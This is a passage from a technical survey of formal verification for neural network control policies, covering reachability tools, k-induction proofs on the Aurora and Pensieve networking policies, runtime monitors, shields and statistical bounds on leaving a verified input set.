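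*Constraint-Aware Refinement for Safety Verification of Neural Feedback Loops* (Rober and How, 2024) saves computation in a similar way when verifying whole runs. Its method, CARV, uses a model of the system to compute a set containing every state the system can reach at each step. Computing these sets one step at a time is fast, but they become loose as overestimates accumulate (the wrapping effect). Treating several steps as a single formula is slower but gives tighter sets. CARV uses the fast method until a set touches an obstacle, then recalculates that set with the slower one. Sets that touch no obstacle can stay loose. Both methods produce sets that contain every reachable state, so switching between them preserves the safety guarantee.

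In the main test, a simulated ground robot had to avoid two obstacles for 52 steps. The quick sets were good enough for the first 35. CARV finished the proof in 9.3 seconds, while splitting the starting states into 648 cells took 540 seconds and used all 32 gigabytes of the computer's memory. Rober and How's claim that other methods need up to 60 times as much time and 40 times as much memory comes from this comparison. A method that treated all the steps as one formula ran out of memory after 40 steps. A fixed schedule of careful calculations took 9.7 seconds but failed to prove safety because two of its sets touched an obstacle. CARV's advantage was much smaller on a simpler problem, where it took 3.1 seconds and splitting took 21.

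### What recent verifiers achieve

Zhou and colleagues brought the idea of discarding proved regions into α,β-CROWN. After each attempt, their method cuts off the part of a cell that the bounds have proved, then shrinks the cell to the smallest box around the rest. It can also apply the constraints directly to the bounds on individual neurons, which is more precise but takes longer. The method uses a specialised calculation on graphics processors instead of the general-purpose solver that slowed earlier methods. In one comparison, a round took 0.0028 seconds instead of 2.47, with similar accuracy.

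Shrinking can remove more after a split, as the toy policy shows. The limit of 0.2 does not shrink the box when applied to the whole unit square, because x1 and x2 can each still take any value from 0 to 1. After a split at x1 = 0.5, the limit can remove every window with x2 below 0.3 from the upper half. Zhou and colleagues therefore shrink the cells after splitting them.

Counting cells is a poor way to compare verifiers, because a verifier can produce fewer cells and take longer. On the ACAS Xu benchmark, the more precise version reduced the number of cells from 7.2 million to 1.5 million and the total time from 281 to 169 seconds. Simple shrinking left 2.6 million cells but took 150 seconds. On a benchmark of networks for computer systems, the more precise version halved the number of cells but nearly doubled the running time.

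Some harder problems required the precise version. For one stability proof of a simulated quadrotor, the verifier did not finish in three days without these cuts. It took 58 hours and 2.6 billion cells with simple shrinking, and 22 hours and 1.1 billion cells with the precise version. For a larger set of states, only the precise version finished, after 29 hours.

CLIPPER extends branch and bound to whole runs by splitting the states at later steps as well as the starting states. On two control tasks, Akinwande and colleagues compared this with splitting only the starting states, allowing 96 cells each. Splitting later states too gave final sets 1.4 to 1.7 times smaller in volume, but took 15 to 25 per cent longer.

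The 2026 verification competition gives a rough idea of how much branch and bound contributes overall. SuperSimple, which computes bounds once and never splits, found 1,007 counterexamples, compared with 1,182 for the winner, α,β-CROWN. But it proved only 544 properties, compared with 1,982. Part of this gap arose because SuperSimple ran without a graphics processor and returned results on fewer benchmarks. Still, one would expect a wider gap in proofs, which have to cover every input in the range, than in counterexamples, which need only one.

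Vibecheck, a new branch-and-bound tool, came second, settling 3,108 queries, 56 fewer than the winner. Its developers built it in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code, and the organisers recorded no incorrect results for it.

Support for constraints between inputs is less mature than support for boxes. Only six of the thirteen tools scored in the competition's extended track, where four of the six benchmarks exist only in the new specification format. An engineer whose tool accepts only boxes can still use strips, but needs many more cells.

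## Using the overlap between successive windows

The refinements so far narrow the set of windows that a single decision may receive. A query about several decisions in a row can also use the overlap between windows. In any environment, each window repeats all but the oldest entry of the one before it. *On Reducing Undesirable Behavior in Deep Reinforcement Learning Models* (2023) calls this relation a sliding window and describes it as common in computer networking. Engineers can usually rely on it because the policy's own software shifts the entries.

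### What the overlap rules out

Without the limit of 0.2 on changes, the toy policy u = 0.3 + x2 − x1 can produce a negative action, for example at the window (1, 0). The overlap limits how many negative actions can come in a row. Five successive readings a, b, c, d and e form the windows (a, b), (b, c), (c, d) and (d, e), and the four actions add up to

4 × 0.3 + (b − a) + (c − b) + (d − c) + (e − d) = 1.2 + e − a.

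The middle readings cancel, and e − a is at least −1 because every reading lies between 0 and 1. The sum is therefore at least 0.2, so at least one of the four actions is 0.05 or more. Three actions in a row can be negative. For example, the readings 1, 0.68, 0.36 and 0.04 give u = −0.02 each time.

A verifier that treated the four windows as unrelated could pick (1, 0) four times. The overlap prevents this, because the window after (1, 0) must begin with 0, and any window that begins with 0 gives an action of at least 0.3. The requirement u ≥ 0 still fails for a single decision, but the overlap lets the verifier prove requirements on several decisions, such as "the policy never outputs a negative opening four times in a row".

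The overlap also shrinks the query. Five successive Aurora windows have 150 entries in total, but these come from only 14 observations, or 42 numbers.

The rule fails if the software changes old entries. Suppose an interval has a mean delay of 33 milliseconds when the smallest so far is 30, so its latency ratio is 1.1. If a later interval averages 25 milliseconds and the software recomputes the old ratios, that entry becomes 1.32. A query that requires the shared entries to match would exclude this step, so a proof would not cover it.

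### How whiRL describes a run

Eliyahu and colleagues built their tool, whiRL, around this overlap. The user gives whiRL the policy's network, a range for every input, a number of decisions k, and three conditions on windows:

- I(w) is true if a run may start at window w;
- T(w, w′) is true if window w′ may follow window w;
- B(w) is true if w is bad, or alternatively G(w) is true if w is good.

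Whether a window counts as good or bad depends on both the inputs it contains and the action the policy chooses for it. For example, a window might be bad for Aurora if it shows heavy packet loss and the policy raises the sending rate.

whiRL then puts k copies of the network side by side and treats them as one large network, with k times as many inputs and outputs. The input condition P requires the first window to satisfy I and each neighbouring pair to satisfy T. The output condition Q describes the violation. An ordinary verifier, Marabou, can solve the resulting query.

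Eliyahu and colleagues illustrate this with a network with two inputs between −1 and 1. The environment raises both inputs by up to 0.5 when the output is positive and lowers them by up to 0.5 otherwise. For three decisions, the combined network has six inputs and three outputs, and the verifier looks for a run in which some output reaches 10. P has to constrain the outputs as well as the inputs, because the direction of each step depends on the previous output. Marabou allows conditions on outputs in P, but like most verifiers it needs every condition to be linear or piecewise linear.

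In that example T describes the environment exactly, so any counterexample is a real run. The looser T for Aurora leaves the network's response almost unconstrained, so it can cause false alarms but cannot cause the verifier to miss a violation. A rule that wrongly excluded a real step could cause a miss.

### Searching up to a fixed length

Bounded model checking looks for violations in runs of at most k windows. For a requirement that something bad never happens, known as a safety property, the verifier looks for windows w₁ to wₖ that satisfy

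I(w₁) ∧ T(w₁, w₂) ∧ … ∧ T(wₖ₋₁, wₖ) ∧ [B(w₁) ∨ … ∨ B(wₖ)],

where ∧ means "and" and ∨ means "or". A solution is a run that starts correctly and reaches a bad window. It refutes the requirement, provided that T allows only real steps. If there is no solution, the requirement holds for the first k windows of every run, but the next window could still be bad.

Liveness properties require something good to happen eventually. No finite run can violate such a requirement on its own, because the good event might come one step later. whiRL therefore looks for a loop:

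I(w₁) ∧ T(w₁, w₂) ∧ … ∧ T(wₖ₋₁, wₖ) ∧ ¬G(w₁) ∧ … ∧ ¬G(wₖ) ∧ [wₖ = w₁ ∨ … ∨ wₖ = wₖ₋₁].

If the last window equals an earlier one, the policy will choose the same actions again, and the run can repeat forever without reaching a good window. Loops in Aurora have a simple form. If two measurements p and q alternate, the window p, q, p, q, … is followed by q, p, q, p, … and then by the first window again. The sending rate can keep falling throughout the loop because Aurora's window does not contain the rate.

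Some violations never repeat a window. For example, the policy u = x2 − x1 violates the requirement that u is eventually 0 or more when the readings are 1, 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. Every action is negative, and no window occurs twice. The actions around any loop add up to 0, so they cannot all be negative, and the search finds no violation however large k is. Eliyahu and colleagues leave such violations to future work.

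Windows also cannot repeat if they contain a counter, such as Pensieve's number of pieces left to download. For these systems, whiRL drops the loop condition and requires only that every window from some position onwards is not good. Eliyahu and colleagues call this bounded liveness.

### Four requirements on Aurora

Eliyahu and colleagues checked four requirements on their retrained Aurora. All four use the delay ranges from the earlier query about excellent conditions, with latency gradients between −0.01 and 0.01 and latency ratios between 1.00 and 1.01. Every sending ratio is 1 in excellent conditions and at least 2, with no upper limit, under heavy loss. A link with a small queue can have both low delay and heavy loss because it drops packets before they can wait long.

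| Requirement | Conditions | Result | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rate eventually changes | Excellent | No loop found for k up to 10 | Seconds |
| The rate eventually rises | Excellent | Violated at k = 2 | Seconds |
| The rate falls at the next decision | Heavy loss | Violated at k = 1 | Seconds |
| The rate eventually falls | Heavy loss | No loop found for k up to 8; no answer for k = 9 and 10 | Seconds for k up to 3, minutes for 4 to 6, hours for 7 and 8, then the 24-hour limit |

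In the counterexample to an eventual rise, Aurora keeps lowering its rate in excellent conditions until it reaches the minimum, then stays there. This behaviour satisfies the requirement that the rate eventually changes, which is much weaker than it sounds because it forbids only an output of exactly 0 for ever.

These queries can start from any window, so a safety requirement on Aurora is the same as a query about one window, and the overlap cannot help with it. The two requirements for which no counterexample was found are liveness properties, and the results do not rule out longer loops or violations that never repeat.

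### Proofs for runs of any length

Amir and colleagues added k-induction to whiRL 2.0 to close this gap. For a liveness property, the verifier looks for k successive windows, none of them good:

T(w₁, w₂) ∧ … ∧ T(wₖ₋₁, wₖ) ∧ ¬G(w₁) ∧ … ∧ ¬G(wₖ).

This query has no starting condition, so the windows can come from any point in a run. If there is no solution, every stretch of k windows in every run contains a good one, and the property holds for runs of any length. For the toy policy and the property that u is eventually 0 or more, the query has a solution at k = 3, with the readings 1, 0.68, 0.36 and 0.04, but none at k = 4.

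A solution to this query is inconclusive, because a good window may follow immediately. The user can then try a larger k. For the policy u = x2 − x1, the query has a solution for every k, so k-induction never ends, and the loop search finds no violation either.

Safety properties need two queries. The first is bounded model checking for the first k windows. The second looks for k acceptable windows followed by a bad one:

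T(w₁, w₂) ∧ … ∧ T(wₖ, wₖ₊₁) ∧ ¬B(w₁) ∧ … ∧ ¬B(wₖ) ∧ B(wₖ₊₁).

If neither has a solution, no run can reach a bad window. Suppose every run of the toy system starts with two equal readings, and T lets each new reading differ from the previous one by at most 0.2. The requirement u ≥ 0 can then be proved with k = 1, because the first action is 0.3 and every later action is at least 0.1. The window (1, 0) violates the requirement, but no window can lead to it. If every window were a possible start, as for Aurora, (1, 0) would refute the requirement.

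whiRL 2.0 alternates between the two methods. At each k it first looks for a violation and then tries k-induction, and it raises k by one if neither gives an answer. With this approach, Amir and colleagues report two proofs for Aurora. In excellent conditions the rate eventually rises, with a proof at k = 2 that took a few seconds. Under heavy loss it eventually falls, with a proof at k = 5 that took about four and a half hours.

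The second proof is stronger than any of the earlier searches on that requirement. If Aurora lowers its rate at least once in any five successive windows under heavy loss, there can be no loop of any length in which it never slows down, so there is no need to search for loops of nine or ten windows. The proof took far longer than the loop search at k = 5, although the two teams used different computers. One likely reason is that an open stretch of five windows has 42 free values, while a loop of five windows repeats the same five observations and so has only 15.

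"Eventually" is also a weaker guarantee than an engineer might want. The proof at k = 2 would mean that at least one of any two successive decisions in excellent conditions raises the rate, but the other could lower it by more. If Aurora's output alternated between 0.01 and −1, each pair of decisions would multiply the rate by 1.00025 and divide it by 1.025. After 100 decisions the rate would be below 30 per cent of its starting value, and the property would still hold. Ruling this out requires a limit on the size of the decreases or a requirement on the total change over several decisions.

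### A proof and a counterexample for the same requirement

The result for excellent conditions contradicts the earlier one. Eliyahu and colleagues found a loop in which Aurora never raises its rate, while Amir and colleagues proved that it eventually does, and say that they used the same formulation. The two results cannot both be right for one network with the same ranges and the same rule T, because a loop can be repeated any number of times, so a loop without good windows gives a solution to the k-induction query for every k, including 2.

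Neither paper explains the difference. The published conference version of the whiRL 2.0 paper repeats the claim without comment. The slides of the conference talk and the description of the released software, *whiRL 2.0 verification tool for deep reinforcement-learning systems* (2021), do not explain it either. The documents suggest three possibilities.

The networks may differ, since Amir and colleagues describe a single layer of 48 neurons, while the original Aurora has two layers that add up to 48. They may have trained a new network or described the old one loosely. Training can matter, because Amir and colleagues trained several versions of Aurora to similar rewards and found that they reacted differently to unusual patterns of loss. However, Eliyahu and colleagues repeated their queries during seven episodes of training, and the eventual rise did not hold at any stage.

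The ranges may also differ. Eliyahu and colleagues give numbers for excellent conditions, but the appendix to the whiRL 2.0 paper gives the ranges as −ε to ε and 1 to 1 + ε, with no value for ε. A smaller ε would make the requirement easier to prove.

Amir and colleagues may instead have proved the weaker requirement, that the rate eventually changes, and described it wrongly. They write that the earlier work formulated two liveness properties of Aurora that whiRL could not verify. The earlier work had three liveness properties, of which it refuted the eventual rise and left open the eventual change in excellent conditions and the eventual fall under heavy loss. The slides by Amir and colleagues also list the eventual change and the eventual rise as separate properties. However, both the text and the appendix of their paper clearly require a positive output, which counts against this explanation.

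The explanation that a requirement was mislabelled fits the wording best, but it is still a guess. The released software includes the original experiments, so running both queries on both networks could settle the question. Until someone does, an engineer should not rely on the proof that Aurora eventually speeds up. Nothing contradicts the proof for heavy loss, but if the networks differ, that proof applies only to the newer one.

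### Inputs that depend on each other

Pensieve poses a problem that Aurora does not, because the size of each piece of video ties its download time to its throughput. Suppose each piece lasts 4 seconds at a bitrate of 300 kilobits per second, which makes it 1.2 megabits. If the download takes between 4 and 15 seconds, the throughput lies between 0.08 and 0.3 megabits per second. A box with these two ranges also includes the combination of 15 seconds and 0.3 megabits per second, which would require a piece of 4.5 megabits instead of 1.2.

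A constraint that the product equals 1.2 would remove these pairs, but it is not linear. Each decision also affects the next, because the bitrate that Pensieve chooses determines the size of the next piece. Fixing the download time solves the problem, since the throughput is then the size divided by a known number. Eliyahu and colleagues conclude that a policy is easier to verify if it is designed with inputs that do not depend closely on each other.

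Eliyahu and colleagues used bounded liveness to check two requirements for runs that start after one download. When downloads are faster than playback, Pensieve should eventually pick something better than the lowest resolution. whiRL found a violation for every k from 2 to 8. At k = 8, the counterexample is a 36-second video in which every piece after the first has the lowest resolution, although the connection could carry more. When downloads are slow and the player's buffer is nearly empty, Pensieve should eventually pick the lowest resolution. whiRL found no violation for the same values of k, and the checks took from a few seconds to about an hour. They suspect that the training reward explains the difference, because it heavily penalises pauses in playback.

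The second result covers only videos of up to 36 seconds. Amir and colleagues proved the requirement for slow networks with no limit on length, assuming 4-second pieces and download times of 4 to 15 seconds, which they call realistic. The proof took about 20 minutes. It used k = 1, so each query contains a single window and the proof doesn't use the overlap.

The proof covers much less than this summary suggests. According to the appendix, it uses 111 download times, spaced 0.1 seconds apart, and in each case all eight past downloads took the same time. The buffer and the last bitrate are also fixed, so the only input that varies within a case is the number of pieces left. The proof does not cover a steady download time of 4.05 seconds, or a window in which one piece took 5 seconds and the next took 12. Download times on a real network fluctuate, so most windows that Pensieve would receive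 on a slow connection fall outside the proof.

The requirement also changed. Eliyahu and colleagues counted any resolution above the lowest as a failure to respond. In the appendix by Amir and colleagues, Pensieve passes if the highest of its six resolutions is not its first choice, so it could pick the second highest at every step and still pass.

Strips like those in the previous section would close the gaps between the steps. For a piece of 1.2 megabits and a download time between 4.0 and 4.1 seconds, the throughput lies between 0.292 and 0.3 megabits per second, so a box with these two ranges contains every real pair. If all eight downloads took the same time to within 0.1 seconds, 110 such boxes would be enough. If each could take any time between 4 and 15 seconds, a full grid would need 110⁸ boxes, or about 2 × 10¹⁶, so a verifier would have to split far more selectively.

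### Multi-step proofs since 2021

*Safe and Reliable Training of Learning-Based Aerospace Controllers* (Mandal, Amir and colleagues, 2024) later extended k-induction to a simulated spacecraft that has to dock with another. The policy reads the spacecraft's position and velocity in two dimensions, so there is no window of past observations. Instead of the overlap between windows, the known equations of motion link each copy of the network to the next.

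The proof that the spacecraft eventually moves towards its target needs a quantity that always falls. Distance alone does not work, because the spacecraft sometimes has to turn round first. The proof therefore requires that after some number of steps k, either the distance or the speed has fallen by at least a fixed amount ε. It measures both as sums of absolute values, |x| + |y| for distance and likewise for speed, which keeps the conditions piecewise linear. If the distance never fell, the speed would have to keep falling by at least ε until it became negative, which is impossible.

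Mandal and colleagues divided the states into 71 regions, which covered positions up to 25 metres from the target along each axis. The verifier proved this property in all of them. The required k ranged from 1 to 12, with a median of 3. Half of the regions took less than two seconds each, and the slowest took 72 minutes. Regions near the target were the hardest to verify.

The proof applies only to a retrained network with two layers of 20 neurons, because the original, with two layers of 256, was slow to verify and had counterexamples in many regions for every k that Mandal and colleagues tried. The proof also assumes that the spacecraft stays within the region they checked, and it does not show that the spacecraft arrives. To show that, they would also need to prove that the spacecraft keeps getting closer once it has started to approach, which they leave to future work.

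Mandal and colleagues also tried dividing the states into cells and recording which cells the spacecraft could reach from each. This produced chains of cells that circled forever or left the region, similar to the spurious paths in predicate abstraction, and finer cells did not remove them. Training a second network alongside the policy worked better. This network's output must fall by at least a fixed amount at every step until the spacecraft reaches the target, and must be higher in every unsafe state than at the start of the run. A verifier can check these conditions one step at a time, and together they prove that the spacecraft arrives safely. The researchers describe this as their most complete result.

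Tools that compute reachable sets can follow simulated vehicles for about 50 steps, as in the tests of CLIPPER and CARV, but they give no guarantee beyond the last step. An annual competition compares such tools on agreed benchmarks. Its latest report, *ARCH-COMP26 AINNCS* (Sasaki and colleagues, 2026), covers systems whose state follows a differential equation that depends on the neural network's output. Aurora does not fit this form easily, because nobody can write a single equation for how the Internet responds to a change in sending rate.

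Aurora and Pensieve themselves have a more recent study. Zangooei, Weil and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing Symbolic Properties for DRL Agents in Systems and Networking*, also use two copies of a policy, but the second copy reads an altered version of the same window instead of the next one. They require

f(π(x), π(x + s)) ≤ d

for every window x in a broad set of ranges and every permitted change s, where π is the policy, f compares the two actions and d is a tolerance. For robustness, s may change each entry slightly and f is the size of the difference between the actions. For monotonicity, s raises one entry, such as the loss, and f measures how far the action moves in the wrong direction. Their tool, diffRL, breaks each query into smaller ones that compare particular outputs of the two copies, so that existing verifiers can handle them.

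Zangooei and colleagues say that whiRL can check only "point properties", meaning behaviour around fixed inputs. This is accurate for the Pensieve proof but less accurate for the Aurora queries, which cover a range for each measurement and put no upper limit on the loss. Zangooei and colleagues' own properties still cover far more of the input space, and they don't require anyone to judge which conditions count as excellent.

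A robustness proof of this kind still covers only one decision. In Aurora, an error in a single measurement stays in the window for ten decisions. If the error can shift each output by 0.1, it can change the sending rate by about 0.25 per cent at each decision and about 2.5 per cent over all ten. The changed rate can then affect the delays and losses that Aurora measures next, and comparing two windows does not account for this effect.

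## Excluding histories that are rare but possible

Some requirements fail on windows that the deployed system rarely produces. Suppose the toy sensor's reading usually changes by at most 0.2 per step, but drops by 0.5 when someone opens a door. The window (0.9, 0.4) is then reachable, and the policy outputs −0.2 on it, which violates the requirement u ≥ 0. The engineer can retrain the policy or exclude such windows from the query. Excluding them breaks the no-loss rule for refinement, so the resulting proof supports a weaker conclusion.

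### What the proof still covers

Let C be the set of windows that remain in the query. A proof over C guarantees that the action is acceptable at every step where the window lies in C. For the toy policy, C can contain every window in the unit square whose reading falls by at most 0.3.

A proof over C gives no information about actions outside C, so it cannot distinguish the toy policy from the policy max(0, 0.3 + x2 − x1), which gives the same actions inside C. The toy policy violates the requirement at every window outside C, while the other policy never violates it.

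A guarantee about single actions applies again as soon as the window returns to C, but a guarantee about a whole run may not. In the road example from Daggitt and colleagues, one bad reading may send the car off the road. Each step of the induction assumes that the car is on the road, so later accurate readings do not make the proof apply again.

The engineer can also keep every window and weaken the requirement. Over the whole square, the toy policy satisfies u ≥ −0.7. The two results are compatible, and together they describe the policy better than either alone.

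### Searching for the widest range

If an engineer doesn't know where to cut a range, the binary search that Amir and colleagues built into whiRL 2.0 can look for the cutoff. The search relies on monotonicity: a requirement that holds over a set also holds over every subset. As a range shrinks, the correct answer can therefore change only once, from "violated" to "proved".

For the toy policy, let d be the largest fall that the query permits. The requirement holds for d = 0 and fails for d = 1. The search tests the midpoint, 0.5, which fails, then 0.25, which passes, then 0.375 and 0.3125, which both fail. After ten queries, the largest value that passed and the smallest that failed are less than 0.001 apart, on either side of the true limit of 0.3. The engineer should use the largest value that passed. A query that runs out of time has to count as a failure, so the search may end below the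 true limit.

The search finds the widest range only for the one number it varies. Suppose the query can only set an upper limit on x1 and a lower limit on x2. The requirement then holds in three boxes: x1 ≤ 0.3 with any x2, x2 ≥ 0.7 with any x1, and x1 ≤ 0.8 with x2 ≥ 0.5. None of these boxes contains another, so no single box is the widest.

Amir and colleagues ran two such searches on Aurora, both at low, steady delay. The first kept every sending ratio at 1 and varied the output to find how sharply Aurora can slow down in excellent conditions. This search weakens the requirement rather than excluding more windows. The second set an upper limit P on the sending ratios and looked for the smallest lower limit L such that Aurora always slows down when all ten ratios lie between L and P. Each search took a few seconds.

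The published procedure for L stops once the passing and failing values are within 1 of each other. This is coarse, since a sending ratio of 2 means that half the packets were lost and a ratio of 3 means two thirds. The procedure also assumes that the requirement holds when L equals P, so if every query fails, it returns P unchecked. An engineer should therefore run one more query over the range that the search returns.

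### Aurora policies that fail when losses fluctuate

Amir and colleagues applied the search for L to their retrained versions of Aurora. Some versions failed only when the highest sending ratio in the window was at least twice the lowest. For others, failure depended on the absolute values of the ratios. A policy of this second kind might always slow down when all the ratios lie between 1 and some number M, but not when the range extends slightly above M. Taken literally, such a policy would also slow down when no packets are lost, because the range includes 1.

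An engineer might want to exclude windows in which the sending ratio varies by a factor of two, since they should be rare on a link with steady losses, but how rare they are depends on the link. Suppose a link drops each packet independently with probability one half. If Aurora sends 100 packets per interval, about one window in 3,800 has this much variation. With 10 packets per interval, more than nine in ten do, because the number of packets that arrive varies much more relative to its average.

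A change in conditions produces the same pattern on any link. When the loss rate jumps from zero to one half, the sending ratio rises from 1 to 2, and the next nine windows contain both old and new values. A rule that excluded fluctuating windows would remove the start of every such change, when Aurora's reaction matters most. An engineer cannot dismiss these histories without evidence about the links where the policy will run, even if they look odd in a counterexample.

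### How many windows one outlier removes

Each reading stays in Aurora's window for ten decisions, so a single outlier puts ten successive windows outside C. Ten outliers in a row put 19 windows outside C, while ten widely spaced outliers put 100 outside. If every tenth reading is an outlier, no window lies in C, although 90 per cent of the readings are in range.

Proofs about several decisions exclude more histories than proofs about one. The proof that Aurora slows down at least once in five decisions under heavy loss applies only to stretches of 14 observations that all show heavy loss. A single interval with milder loss therefore excludes the 14 overlapping stretches that contain it.

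Small cuts to many inputs also add up. Suppose an engineer trims the most extreme 0.1 per cent of values from each of Aurora's 30 inputs. The cut removes 0.1 per cent of windows if the trimmed values always occur in the same windows, and 30 × 0.1 = 3 per cent if they never occur together. At ten decisions a second, 3 per cent is about 26,000 decisions a day.

To account for the removed windows, the engineer can prove that they never occur, detect them during operation and switch to a fallback, or bound their probability. A proof restores the full guarantee, but it depends on facts about the environment and the software that records the readings. A classifier trained to recognise feasible histories does not provide such a proof. No proof exists for a room whose door can open, so only the other two options remain.

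### Detecting an exit and switching to a fallback

Before it acts, a deployed system can test whether each window lies in C, which takes 60 comparisons for a box with 30 inputs. If the window lies outside C, the system takes a fallback action instead of the policy's. If a verifier has proved that the policy acts acceptably throughout C, and someone has shown that the fallback is acceptable at every other window in the box, then every window in the box leads to an acceptable action. This guarantee applies to the combined controller rather than the policy alone, and it holds however often windows leave C.

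For the toy policy, the fallback can shut the valve by setting u to 0, which satisfies u ≥ 0. Whether this is safe for the equipment is a separate, run-level question.

*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes a general form of this arrangement. A monitor watches the system and its main controller, and a backup controller replaces or adjusts the action when necessary. The main controller can also be a person. In May 2016, a student pilot lost consciousness in an F-16, which dived from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in under ten seconds. An automatic system detected the coming crash, levelled the wings and pulled the aircraft up.

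The switch has to happen while the backup can still succeed. As Hobbs and colleagues point out, a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour has not yet hit anything but can no longer stop. Suppose a car travels at a constant 20 metres per second and can brake at 8 metres per second squared. It needs 20²/(2 × 8) = 25 metres to stop. If the monitor checks ten times a second, the car covers 2 metres between checks, so the monitor has to start braking at any check where the wall is less than 27 metres away.

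C describes only recent readings, but recovery depends on the state of the whole system, so a window leaving C does not by itself show whether the backup can still succeed. For a run-level guarantee, the engineer must also prove that recovery is still possible whenever a window leaves C. That proof needs a model of the system, and Hobbs and colleagues warn that such guarantees become invalid when the real system departs significantly from its model.

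*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) proposes the same approach for systems that include large general-purpose models. A monitor checks whether the assumptions behind the safety argument still hold, and a simple verified controller takes over when they do not. Engineers call this the Simplex principle.

A monitor can also check the action instead of the window. *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X* (2025) derives a condition for safe actions from a formal model of a car. The monitor then overrides any action that violates this condition. For the toy policy, the monitor would replace every negative u with 0, which needs no neural network verifier. Verification in advance is still useful where checking each action takes too long or, according to the paper, where there is no obvious fallback.

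Some monitors learn what normal operation looks like. Rotman, Schapira and Tamar (2020), in *Online Safety Assurance for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, tested several on Pensieve, including a statistical model that flagged unfamiliar histories of network throughput. After three flagged steps in a row, the system switched to a simple rule based on how much video was in the buffer. The delay prevents a single noisy measurement from triggering the switch, but Pensieve still makes the first two flagged decisions. A conditional guarantee covers no decisions outside C, so it needs an exact test that acts immediately.

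Switching too readily can also reduce performance. When network conditions matched the training data, the monitored version of Pensieve performed better than the simple rule but worse than Pensieve alone. *Safety Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems in Out-of-Distribution Scenarios* (2025) argues that unfamiliar inputs are often harmless. Its monitor therefore predicts safety violations directly, with probabilistic guarantees. Similarly, a window outside C may still lead to a good action.

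### Deciding where a shield acts

A shield is a program that checks each proposed action against a set of rules and replaces it if it breaks them. Corsi, Amir and colleagues (2024), in *Verification-Guided Shielding for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, measured how much computation this takes. In Particle World, a simulation in which an agent moves towards a target among obstacles, running the shield at every step multiplied the computing time by 31 to 40. The shield changed only 5 to 11 per cent of the actions. Corsi and colleagues therefore use verification to find where the shield is unnecessary:

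1. A sampling program called ε-ProVe splits the input space into regions and labels a region safe if it finds no violation there.
2. The verifier Marabou checks the regions labelled safe, and any region with a violation becomes unsafe.
3. A clustering program merges the unsafe regions into fewer, larger ones. In Particle World there were about 60,000 before merging.
4. A solver can turn the merged regions into a compact logical formula.
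5. At each step, the system checks whether the current input lies in an unsafe region and runs the shield only if it does.

Merging can add some safe inputs to the unsafe regions, which wastes computation but does not weaken the guarantee. Corsi and colleagues left the fourth step out of their timed tests because it made the system slightly slower.

In Particle World, the shield ran at 29 to 45 per cent of the steps, and the computing time fell to between 13 and 22 times that of the unshielded policy. The advance verification took about two hours per policy. In a second task, where a robot navigates without a map, the shield ran at between 1 and 62 per cent of the steps, depending on the policy. Corsi and colleagues skipped the second step in this task to save time, so the guarantee there is only probabilistic.

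The formal check matters because sampling can miss unsafe inputs. Marzari and colleagues report that, on one aircraft benchmark, an exact method took 6,352 seconds to list all the unsafe inputs, while ε-ProVe took 0.65 seconds but covered only 90.5 per cent of them. The shield should therefore run in every region that a verifier has not proved safe, including those it could not decide.

The regions where the shield is off serve as C. However, the method is designed for systems whose input describes the full state, and whoever writes the shield's rules has to know how the environment behaves. With a window of 30 inputs, there could also be too many regions to manage.

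### Bounding the probability of an exit

If there is no fallback, the engineer can estimate p, the probability that the window at a given step lies outside C. No window in C leads to a violation, so the probability of a violation at that step is at most p. Over T steps, the probability of at least one violation is at most T × p.

Windows can often fall outside C even when p is small. A system that makes ten decisions a second makes 864,000 a day, so if one window in a million lies outside C, this happens 0.86 times a day on average. If each window has ten entries and outliers are isolated, each outlier puts ten consecutive windows outside C and affects ten decisions, so an outlier arrives about every 12 days. If one in a million is instead the probability that a single reading is an outlier, about 8.6 windows a day lie outside C.

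Logs can provide an upper limit on the probability p that a window lies outside C. The chance that n independent samples all lie inside C is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is about 5 per cent when p = 3/n. If all n samples lie inside C, the engineer can therefore state with 95 per cent confidence that p is at most about 3/n. Showing with the same confidence that p is below one in a million takes about three million independent samples, all inside C.

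A system that makes ten decisions a second records three million windows in three and a half days, but successive ten-entry windows share nine entries, so they are not independent. Keeping only every tenth window removes this overlap, but collecting three million windows then takes 35 days, and readings taken on the same link on the same afternoon still resemble each other. If all the windows come from 50 connections whose conditions barely change, the evidence is closer to 50 independent samples than to three million, and the limit on p is about 6 per cent.

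Counting whole runs is safer. If 3,000 independent runs contain no exit, the engineer can state with 95 per cent confidence that at most about 0.1 per cent of runs contain one. The engineer has to fix C before collecting this sample. Otherwise, the engineer could widen the ranges until every logged window fits, which would guarantee that the log contains no exits.

A short test can miss rare collisions. Corsi and colleagues studied five Particle World policies that had no collisions in 100 random trials, which by this rule puts an upper bound of only about 3 per cent on the collision rate. The verifier found unsafe inputs for all five, and further tests without the shield gave collision rates of 0.21 to 0.62 per cent. If those rates are per trial, a policy with a rate of 0.21 per cent has about an 81 per cent chance of completing 100 trials without a collision.

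Testing cannot practically verify very low limits. Hobbs and colleagues cite the standard in commercial aviation, where an "extremely improbable" failure has a probability of one in a billion per flight hour. Demonstrating this by the 3/n rule would take three billion flight hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years for a single aircraft.

A probability model can replace the sample. *Generating Probabilistic Safety Guarantees for Neural Network Controllers* combines a verifier's results with assumptions about how two aircraft move. It assumes, for example, that the intruder is equally likely to accelerate upwards, accelerate downwards or hold its vertical speed, and that the system's own aircraft moves against an instruction 20 per cent of the time. For encounters that begin 40 seconds before the aircraft come within 500 feet of each other horizontally, it proves that the probability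 of a near mid-air collision is below 0.0605. A worst-case analysis would reject the controller if any sequence of accelerations, however unlikely, led to a collision.

The bound took about ten days to compute on nine processor cores, and it holds only for the assumed probabilities. It may also be far above the true risk. In a simplified version of the problem, coarse cells gave a bound of 1, which is uninformative, and finer cells reduced it to 0.0268.

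### Changed environments and adversaries

An estimate of p applies only to conditions like those in the sample. A pattern of delays that occurs once in a million windows on an office network may be common on a train. Rotman and colleagues trained Pensieve on each of six sets of network conditions and tested it on the other five. It usually did worse than the simple buffer rule, and sometimes worse than choosing video quality at random. These results show how much a policy's behaviour can change with network conditions, although they measure performance rather than exits from a verified set.

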